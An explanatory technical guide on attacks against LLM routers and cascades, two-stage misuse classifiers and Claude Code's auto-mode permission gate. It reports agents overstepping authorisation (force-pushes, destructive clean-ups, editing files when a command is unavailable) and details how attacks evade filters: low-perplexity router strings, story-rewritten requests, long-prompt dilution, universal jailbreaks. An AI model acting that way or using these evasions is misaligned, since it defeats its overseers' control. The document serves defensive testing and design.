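Sun and colleagues also measured each part of a cascade separately, before and during an attack meant to cause wrong answers.

| What the researchers measured | Before | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's answers that were right | 48% | 16% |
| Gate's decisions that were right | 86.5% | 18% |
| Large model's answers that were right | 76% | 63% |
| Whole cascade's answers that were right | 78% | 21% |

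The large model lost 13 points and the gate lost 68.5. The operator would have done three times as well during the attack by sending everything to the large model.

A gate is usually a small model that reads text the attacker wrote and reduces it to a single score. The attacker only has to move that score past the threshold, which doesn't require changing what the question means. Zhang and colleagues found that the Llama-based router's internal representations of easy questions with the added text were close to those of hard questions. The same text mostly didn't disrupt the large models. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, a model sometimes noted that part of the question looked jumbled but still answered it.

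Larger routers are only sometimes harder to steer. Among the routers in the table, the Llama-based one, which has 8 billion parameters, was the hardest to steer towards the strong model on maths problems. But on the exam questions used by Shafran and colleagues, 95% of the questions it had sent to the weak model moved to the strong one, compared with 78% for the much smaller matrix-factorization router.

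The gate's decision then limits what every later stage can do. For a cascade of two models, Sun and colleagues derive a result that amounts to

extra errors = s × (e₁ − e₂),

where s is the share of requests that stop at the weak model, e₁ is the weak model's error rate on those requests, and e₂ is the error rate the strong model would have had on them. Suppose that 60% of requests normally stop early, and that the weak model gets 5% of these wrong where the strong one would get 3% wrong. The cascade then makes 1.2 percentage points more errors than the strong model alone. If an attack raises the share that stops early to 90%, and the error rates on those requests to 50% and 20%, the difference becomes 27 points.

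A cascade can be more accurate than its strongest model. The cascade in the table scored 78% before the attack, against 76% for its large model. Sun and colleagues conclude that a cascade makes more errors than its strongest model even without an attack, but that follows only if the strong model is at least as accurate as the weak one on the requests that stop early, and better on some, which isn't always the case.

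### From the laboratory to a product

These success rates don't predict how often an attack would work on a particular product. Most of the open-source tests used routers from one project, trained on much the same data, which probably makes it easier for an attack on one to work on another. The researchers also usually set the threshold so that half of the questions went to each model. A service that escalates only 5% of requests has far more that an attack could redirect to the strong model than to the weak one, and the reverse is true at 95%, as the NotDiamond result shows.

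Most experiments used single questions with known answers. A product may also consider the earlier conversation, limit how fast one account can send requests, or hide which model answered. Liu and colleagues note that confidence-based gates may behave differently in deployed systems, in multi-turn conversations and on open-ended tasks. The commercial tests by Shafran and colleagues are two years old, so the products may have changed. A newer small model may also refuse many of the requests that Mixtral answered, which would make rerouting less useful for bypassing safety measures even if it still worked.

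Laboratory results can also make a system look safer than it is, because a customer who saves money on every question has a reason to keep trying long after a researcher's experiment would have ended. A team therefore has to test its own system, with its own threshold and models.

### What each defence achieves and costs

The simplest defence is to block text that looks unnatural. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and strings developed to mislead a router often score high. In a test by Shafran and colleagues, a perplexity filter caught 97% of altered questions with a 3% false alarm rate. When they repeated the attack and also aimed for low perplexity, the same threshold caught none. The new strings still sent the strong model between 51% and 100% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the weak one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, perplexity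 filtering failed completely against additions written in readable English.

Sun and colleagues measured the drawbacks of stricter filtering by testing three filters on the news-headline dataset. The filters were based, respectively, on perplexity, abnormal character patterns, and the number of characters per token, which is low for gibberish.

| Filter | Setting | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests treated as attacks |
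|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Lightest | 14–17% | 7% |
| Perplexity | Strictest | 59–63% | 25% |
| Character patterns | Lightest | 4–16% | 2% |
| Character patterns | Strictest | 22–27% | 7% |
| Characters per token | Lightest | 31–34% | 15% |
| Characters per token | Strictest | 77–81% | 46% |

Cleaning up the altered images was no more successful. Liu and colleagues tried compressing them, adding noise or reducing the number of colours. Compression weakened the attack most, but none of the three methods restored normal escalation.

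Paraphrasing each request before the router reads it should remove odd strings. Shafran and colleagues consider this impractical because it requires another model call for every request and can change wording that the final model needs. If the paraphrasing model costs nearly as much as the strong model, the operator could send every request straight to the strong model for about the same price.

A dedicated detector in front of the router has the best published results. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to compare each request with four known normal ones and take a majority vote. It caught almost every attack in their tests, including strings it had not seen, and took 0.009 seconds per request. Ready-made safety filters did much worse. One flagged nearly all ordinary questions, and another did little better than guessing. When four routers voted on the destination, the attacks still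 succeeded at least 99% of the time.

The detector was trained on the same kinds of attack used to test it, so a new kind may get past it. When attackers had full access to the detector and adapted their attacks to it, 26% to 32% of attacks succeeded. The mitigation tests also covered only attempts to reach the strong model, so inputs that keep the weak model from escalating need a separate test.

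The detector also raises false alarms. Zhang and colleagues put the average rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another, and the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of genuinely complex questions. If attacks are rare, even a 2.5% rate means most flagged requests are harmless. The operator could send flagged requests to the weak model instead of blocking them. This would defeat an attacker who wants the strong model, but one who wants the weak model would only need to set off the detector.

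Per-user limits don't depend on recognising an attack. Shafran and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often. This would penalise people who ask hard questions, and it can't work until the router has enough data on each user. An attacker can also open new accounts. A plain cap is easier to reason about. If the shop allows each account 20 large-model calls a day at 4 cents each, one account can waste at most 80 cents a day, however good the attack. Neither kind of limit protects against suppressed escalation.

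The remaining option is to keep the user's message out of the routing decision. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend routing on information that the application controls, such as the type of task or account, with fixed rules for requests that must go to a particular model. The shop's order record shows whether a customer paid with a voucher and returned only some of the items, so the shop could send every such case to the large model, whatever the message says. Letting customers pick their own subject from a menu would not give this protection, because they could pick whichever subject gets the large model.

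The disadvantage is that the router can no longer separate an easy question from a hard one about the same kind of order. The loss may be small. Elbakoury and colleagues tested a trained router that read the full question, and it reached 96.28% accuracy on 2,500 questions, compared with 96.32% for choosing models at random at the same cost. That was one pair of models on one kind of task, but it suggests first comparing a router with a fixed rule on ordinary traffic. If the router is barely better, the rule is the safer choice. The rule can't replace the gate in a cascade, because the gate has to judge the weak model's answer, which is based on the user's text.

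A team can protect the training data by running both models on its own sample of requests and labelling that sample, instead of relying on public votes. It should also keep a set of trusted requests out of training and compare the router's decisions on them before and after each update.

### A test plan

1. Record how the system behaves on ordinary requests, including the share escalated, the accuracy and the cost for each type of request. Without this baseline, the team can't tell an attack's effect from normal variation.

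2. Test forced escalation on requests that the weak model answers well. Testers alter each request without changing what it asks for. The team records how many newly reach the strong model, how much the bill rises, and whether the answers stay good enough to make arbitrage worthwhile.

3. Test suppressed escalation on a separate set of requests that need the strong model or its safeguards. The team counts how many stay with the weak model, and how many of those get a wrong or harmful answer. Combining the results with those for forced escalation would hide both, because a rise in cost from one can cancel a fall from the other.

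4. Run the whole system and log the small model's answer, the gate's decision and the final answer for every request. Testing the gate alone would miss attacks that work by changing the small model's answer, and would count some changes in routing that never affect the user.

5. Repeat the tests with full access, with scores only and with no access. Testers should know which defences are in place, since the perplexity filter looked effective only until the attackers allowed for it. The team should measure the defences' false alarms on difficult but harmless requests as well as on easy ones.

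6. Report the worst result beside the average, for each version of the attack and each type of request. On OpenRouter, 9 of 40 strings moved everything and the rest moved nothing, so the average success rate was 22.5%. An attacker would keep one of the nine and succeed every time. Averages over requests can mislead in the same way. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right 99% of the time overall and wrong on every question about a particular drug interaction.

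If no attempt succeeds, the team has learned only that these testers failed in the time they had. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the gate, the threshold or either model, because an attack that failed before may work on the new combination.

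## Screening requests for misuse in two stages

Like a router, a misuse filter faces attackers who reword a request until it gets through. It also has to check every message, though hardly any users ask for anything dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both screen for misuse in two stages, and Google DeepMind has tested the same arrangement.

### How Anthropic's filter works

Anthropic's previous filter had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Some testers got around it by breaking a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless to the first classifier. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the second classifier, which wasn't given the prompt. Attacks like these also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under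 another. But because the drop varies between attacks, an attacker who keeps looking may find one that reduces the model's performance less.

Anthropic then built an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to get past but used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. To reduce compute, the next version put a smaller language model in front of it. The final version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces that smaller model with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the system guards.

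1. While Sonnet generates its reply, the probe converts the activations at each token into a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The system keeps a running average of recent scores, so one odd word can't set it off.
2. If the average stays below a threshold, the reply continues and no other model looks at it. This happens with about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the average goes above the threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
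4. The system combines the two scores: final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.
5. If the final score is too high, the system refuses. It did so for 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial from December 2025, which ran the filter on real traffic in the background.

The scores are *logits*, a scale on which 0 stands for a probability of 50%, 2 for 88% and −2 for 12%. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 1.5, and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. If the classifier gives it 3, the final score is 2.45 and the system refuses. If the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65 and the reply continues. But if the probe had given it 5, a classifier score of −1 would still leave the final score at 2.3, and the system would refuse. The classifier therefore can't override a very high probe score, whereas in a cascade where both stages must flag a request,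 the second stage can clear any request the first one flags.

### Training a probe on unfinished replies

The probe has to score a reply before it is finished, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory work, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, because one of the two exchanges is labelled "harmful".

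Anthropic's researchers avoided this by giving each token a weight in the training objective that grows exponentially with its score. Training then barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening paragraph as harmless. It heavily penalizes a confident false alarm, which suits a system where a single alarm can cut off the rest of the reply. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got past the probe, and the two together reduced it most.

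They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every threshold to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use. A probe that read every layer of the guarded model missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe did better than the smaller language model that had previously been the first stage and almost matched the classifier built on Haiku. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would be a serious fault if the probe could refuse requests by itself.

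A probe that reads every layer still takes very little compute. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

### Why the first stage can raise many false alarms

Out of a million exchanges, Anthropic's probe flags about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500, so more than 99% of flagged exchanges continue. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares flagging an exchange to passing a case to a manager. The first stage can have a high false-alarm rate without annoying users, because a flag only triggers a second check.

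If the probe refused requests on its own at the same threshold, it would turn away 110 times as many people. It would need a much higher threshold to refuse only 500, and would then miss more attacks. Escalation lets the builder choose the first threshold mainly to avoid misses and use extra computing time to check the false alarms.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations where a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice, which is a broader category than misuse. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be good enough if every alarm affected a user. The probe caught far more at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, which McKenzie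 and colleagues consider acceptable in a first stage. At a 30% rate, however, the second stage still has to check 30% of the harmless conversations, so the first stage saves at most about 70% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything.

### Four systems compared

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, paid testers tried to get past each of four filters to obtain answers to eight dangerous questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got more than five of the questions answered, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

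| System | Compute (old filter = 100) | Vulnerabilities found | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
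| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, but not all of this saving comes from having two stages. Compute falls 5.4-fold between the second and third rows of the table. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of three, which leaves roughly a factor of two for the cascade.

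The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer systems. Testers found three vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier and the final system combined. If the two were equally easy to break, chance would favour the final system at least this much about 55% of the time. Even the comparison with the old filter, which had 13 vulnerabilities, doesn't prove that the final system is better, because chance would leave the final system with one or none about 15% of the time. The three filters that read whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries between them. Chance would produce a gap that wide from the old filter only about 4% of the time, which is fairly good evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps. These calculations treat each query as a separate attempt, but one tester may send thousands of similar queries, so the true uncertainty is larger.

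The tests also differed in ways that could have raised or lowered the rates. The filters guarded three different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and showed testers sample questions with the marking scheme, which the researchers say made the testers more efficient. Anthropic also cut the reward for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged testers from submitting some attacks that would have counted.

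Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack that gets all eight questions answered in at least half the usual detail. The paid testers in the bounty programme didn't find one for the third system either, but experts outside the programme did, using considerable effort and automated tools. A team that relies on a bounty programme alone could therefore easily conclude that its filter is safer than it is.

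Anthropic announced that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%. That figure compares a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first published version of its classifiers. The final system's refusal rate was only about a third lower than that of the old filter in the table, and it was higher than the rates of the two systems before it. The rates come from different models and periods, so part of the difference may come from what people asked. They also include justified refusals.

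### Measuring whether the two stages see different things

Anthropic's researchers combined the scores because the probe and the classifier seemed to make different mistakes. They compared scores on the red-team exchanges using *Spearman's rank correlation*, which measures how similarly two scores rank the same cases. The Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller language model's. All three learned from the same kind of data, so the difference is probably because activations contain clues that are hard to get from the text.

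Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the two language models' scores helped only modestly, although that pair costs more to run. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to evaluate it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so a builder can start with those.

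Rank correlation can't replace a count of the attacks that both stages miss, because the stages can rank obvious attacks differently and still miss the same subtle ones.

Whether it helps for the two stages to make different errors also depends on how their results are combined. If both stages must flag a request, an attack gets through when either one misses it, so misses that overlap less let slightly more attacks through. If the scores are averaged, a high score from one stage can make up for a low score from the other, so different errors reduce both misses and false alarms, but only for exchanges that the probe escalates.

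McKenzie and colleagues found further evidence that probes and language models make different mistakes. Their cascade sent the cases where the probe was least certain to a language model and averaged the two scores. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters improved on the probe alone, even though Gemma by itself was worse than the probe. With stronger models, the cascade often matched the language model alone while using a third to a half of the compute. It didn't beat the strongest one, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B run on every case.

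Their way of choosing uncertain cases needs to change before anyone uses it on real traffic. They ranked all the cases by probe score and escalated those closest to the median, because the probe's probabilities weren't well calibrated. Half the cases in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between high-stakes cases and the rest. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is an ordinary harmless one, and the system would escalate others like it. The harmful exchanges would mostly score near the top and never reach the language model. A misuse filter should instead escalate the exchanges with the highest scores, as Anthropic's does, or those in a band around the score at which the probe's classification changes.

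The probe also reacted to single words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kind of conversation the probe would be used on significantly improved its results, and may help with mistakes like this.

### Google's probes and very long inputs

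Kramár and colleagues tested probes that read only the user's prompt and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares two of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same prompts as text. The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. The selected probe is the one the researchers chose for their cascade.

| Test set | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
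|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

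The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. The researchers built these prompts by placing a request before, after or between entire codebases, up to about a million tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would get.

The selected probe averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so one short passage is enough to raise an alarm. Using the maximum also raises the risk of false alarms, because a long prompt gives the probe many more chances to be wrong. One of the other designs missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. Training an older kind of probe directly on long prompts also worked, but the training cost 22 times as much. A team that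 tests a probe only on short messages would not notice that it misses attacks or raises false alarms in long prompts.

The table also helps explain why Google's cascade beat Flash alone at a fraction of the cost, and why its error rose when the probe sent Flash too many prompts. The selected probe was better than Flash on known jailbreaks, long prompts and harmless security questions, so replacing the probe's confident verdicts with Flash's can add mistakes. But the error bars for most escalation rates overlap, so the best rate in this study isn't a reliable one for builders to copy.

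The overall error in these comparisons is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting is reasonable when almost all traffic is harmless, but it means a probe can have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe had an overall error of 2.6% but missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those stories without access to the probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic is more optimistic and argues that a model's activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. McKenzie and colleagues note that attacks aimed directly at probes exist, but often require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service don't have. Anthropic's probe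 may be harder to get past than Google's because it reads every layer and follows the reply, while Google's reads one layer and only the prompt. But the two groups used different attacks, so their results don't show whether it is.

### Filtering by topic first

In the system described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first decides only whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, regardless of the user's intentions. Messages on these topics go to a *safety reasoner*, a language model trained to work out which kind of threat, if any, a reply falls under. The reasoner blocks high-risk replies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two stages for the newer model.

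For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations during the reply. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI also trains the model to refuse certain biology requests separately from these classifiers, so that the two safeguards are less likely to fail on the same requests.

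OpenAI tested the two tiers on deliberately difficult examples. The table gives *recall*, the share of high-risk cases that the monitor flagged, for GPT-5.6.

| Domain | Overall | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

These figures describe both tiers working together. A cascade can't catch more than either of its stages, so each tier must have caught at least 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases that reached it. The figures don't show how many of the missed 19.4% each tier let through, and the remedy depends on this. If the topic classifier cleared them all, a better reasoner wouldn't catch any of them. A team running such a system should record which tier cleared each missed case.

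If the overall figure counts a case as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the reply, checking prompts as well as replies added very little in cybersecurity. The monitor missed 19.4% of cases, almost as many as when it read only replies. It would have missed only 5.1% if its errors on prompts and replies were independent. Checking prompts helped more in biology, but the monitor still missed 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.3% expected from independent errors.

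The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing GPT-5.6's safeguards up to the release, often within hours. The attacks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. The institute could see the reasoner's written reasoning and the exact policy, which real attackers can't, so its speed isn't directly comparable to the results of Anthropic's paid testers. OpenAI worked to block the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

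The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra did better in some tests. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. These results cover the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so they don't show how much the two-tier monitor contributed.

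No published test compares a topic filter with a harm detector like Anthropic's on the same traffic, so a builder has to choose mainly by who uses the service. If 3% of a million exchanges concern biology, a perfect topic filter escalates 30,000, fewer than the 55,000 that Anthropic's probe would. On a service for drug researchers where 70% of exchanges concern biology, the filter would escalate 700,000 and save little computation. A harm detector would probably also raise more false alarms there than on general traffic, but it can clear some biology exchanges without escalating them. Cybersecurity is hard to filter by topic because it overlaps with ordinary programming, which is very common.

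A topic filter doesn't have to recognise an attack, so a cleverly worded request that looks harmless still goes to the second stage if it is plainly about biology. To get past the filter, an attacker has to hide the subject itself, and text-based classifiers may miss a hidden subject. OpenAI runs topic classifiers on both text and activations for its more capable models and escalates a message if any of them flags it.

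The topic of a message also stays the same when a company changes its rules. If OpenAI decides to allow vetted researchers more help, it can change what the reasoner permits without changing the topic classifier. A harm detector is trained to tell allowed requests from prohibited ones, so Anthropic may have to retrain both its probe and its classifier when its rules change.

A first stage that filters only by topic leaves more of the judging to the reasoner. In a technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model similar to its safety reasoner, OpenAI notes that such models can need a lot of time and computing power. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate. A topic filter therefore suits a service where few conversations touch the dangerous subjects and the rules change often. Where most users work in those subjects, the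 first stage has to judge harm, and the builder should budget for labelled examples of both harmless expert work and attacks.

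## Checking a stronger agent's actions before they run

A misuse filter checks what people and models write, but an agent that can run commands needs a gate that checks both what an action would do and whether the user agreed to it, because deleting a folder may be routine in one project and disastrous in another.

Claude Code originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. But many users also avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python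 or Node script, which lets an agent do almost anything. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March. In this mode, a classifier model answers permission requests in the user's place. At launch the classifier was Sonnet 4.6, even when the agent it checked was the larger Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the default is now Sonnet 5, and users can choose another model. In many sessions, however, Anthropic's servers review the actions as part of the session's own model requests, and Claude Code makes no separate call to Sonnet 5.

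Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user wanted, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page (*prompt injection*), or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier for the first two because it had real examples of them.

### One command from proposal to refusal

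Suppose a developer at the shop types "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the developer's computer, and others are on a server that the whole team uses. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a shell command to delete them. Anthropic's log of incidents among its own staff includes a similar case.

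1. Claude Code compares the command with the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an "allow" rule normally runs it without further checks. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command. The developer has no rule about deleting branches, so the command goes to the next step.
2. Claude Code approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the project. Listing the branches passed at this step, but deleting them doesn't qualify.
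3. The classifier reads the developer's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls and the proposed command, then outputs a single token meaning yes or no. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If this fast filter had cleared the command, it would have run immediately.
4. The filter flags the command, so the same model judges the same text again, this time with an instruction to reason first. The second reading is cheap because the system can reuse nearly all the computation from the first. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The classifier blocks the command.
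5. The agent receives the denial with a reason, and an instruction to look for a safer method and not for a way around the block. It could ask the developer which branches to remove.
6. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves an action.

At launch, when an unattended run reached either limit, Claude Code ended it because there was no user to ask. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the limits no longer stop an unattended agent that keeps trying.

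The allow rules in the first step can also let through more than the user intended. If a rule approves commands that begin in a certain way, an agent can add a destructive option to the end, and the classifier never checks the command. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all such rules for shell commands, which adds a short delay to each command.

### What the reasoning stage costs

Anthropic tested the launch version on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 generated attempts to send private data outside the company.

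| | False alarms on ordinary work | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the false alarms it receives, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught. The filter catches 93.4% of overeager actions and the two stages together catch 83%, so the reasoning stage wrongly releases 11% of the overeager actions that the filter flags. For the synthetic leaks, the catch rate falls from 98.2% to 94.3%, so the reasoning stage releases 4% of the leaks that the filter flags.

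The figures for overeager actions are rough because they come from only 52 actions. The 17% miss rate means 9 were missed, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 11% represents only about five actions. It is also slightly uncertain because 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, which may mean Anthropic averaged several runs.

The second stage is still probably worth having. If one tool call in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 calls the second stage lets through one more dangerous action and avoids about 810 needless blocks. False alarms would reach the limit of 20, after which the developer has to answer prompts again, in about 235 calls with the fast filter alone and about 5,000 with both stages. A team that can't accept the extra misses could make the fast filter's verdict final for a few kinds of irreversible command and use the reasoning stage for everything else.

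### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes), and the agent tried a force-push, which can overwrite the history of the shared code. The force-push was related to the same work, but the user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as permission for the new one.

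Teaching the classifier to recognise a wider range of dangerous commands would not fix these misses. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions about consent and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which resources to change, how many, or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing files.

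The classifier did little better on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked about 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so it didn't distinguish between them. The requests were much vaguer than ordinary traffic, and Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate. But it suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how precise the requests are.

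Anthropic's current rules for the classifier are stricter about consent. Asking the agent to clean up a repository doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. When a user replies to a block, the reply has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers one action. No approval can clear a short list of "hard" blocks, which includes sending private data outside. But apart from any deny rules the user adds, all of these are instructions to a model, which can misapply them.

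These rules give a lot of weight to a clear instruction in the user's message. *Ajar* (2026) measured how much access several agent defences leave open. In its tests, auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make it was in the user's message. That is mostly how the rules should work, but it means that anyone who can write into the user's message can give consent. If the shop's software pasted customers' emails into that message, the classifier could mistake a customer's sentence for the developer's permission.

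The classifier can also miss a restriction that a developer typed earlier, such as "don't push". It rereads the restriction from the conversation at every check, but Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, and the restriction is lost if the summary omits it. A deny rule in the settings stays in force even after the conversation is condensed.

### What the classifier can't see

Claude Code removes the agent's messages from the text the classifier reads. Otherwise the agent could claim that the user had implicitly approved an action or that a resource was its own, and the classifier might accept the claim. Removing the messages also makes the check useful against an agent that hides its reasons, because the classifier judges only the agent's actions.

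Claude Code also removes tool results from the classifier's input, because planted instructions come from files and web pages. If a web page contains an instruction to send the shop's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads it, but it can still see that the agent is about to send passwords to an address the user didn't mention. A separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning for the agent if something looks like an attack.

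Anthropic compared this design with two others. Including the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching the overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The disadvantage is that the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. If a developer says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or guessed it. It can evaluate a script the agent wrote during the session, because the tool call contains the text, but it doesn't receive the text of a script that was already in the project.

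Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a command that runs whatever clean-up steps a project's Makefile lists. It might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file, each paired with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent with no approval step, though the run without approval also used different software around the agent. The agent was a GLM model, and auto mode's classifier ran on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of the Claude model that normally does the checking, so these figures reflect auto mode's design and not that Claude model's performance.

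Giving the approving model more context didn't solve the problem. When the researchers showed their own approver the full dialogue instead of the command alone, harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, up from 52.0%. It had become stricter but still couldn't tell harmful tasks from safe ones.

The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files changed, whether the command read any passwords and whether it tried to connect to anything, then sends a short report to the model that approves or refuses the command. If the model refuses, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state. On one benchmark, replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, while keeping the same agent and approving model, reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper also blocked 2% of the safe versions of the tasks.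 On a second benchmark, where the danger was more often visible in the command, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Running commands in isolation added about half a second to each one that Caper allowed. The method can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, such as a payment or a message. An attacker could also write a tool that behaves well until it detects that it is no longer in a test, and neither benchmark included such an attacker.

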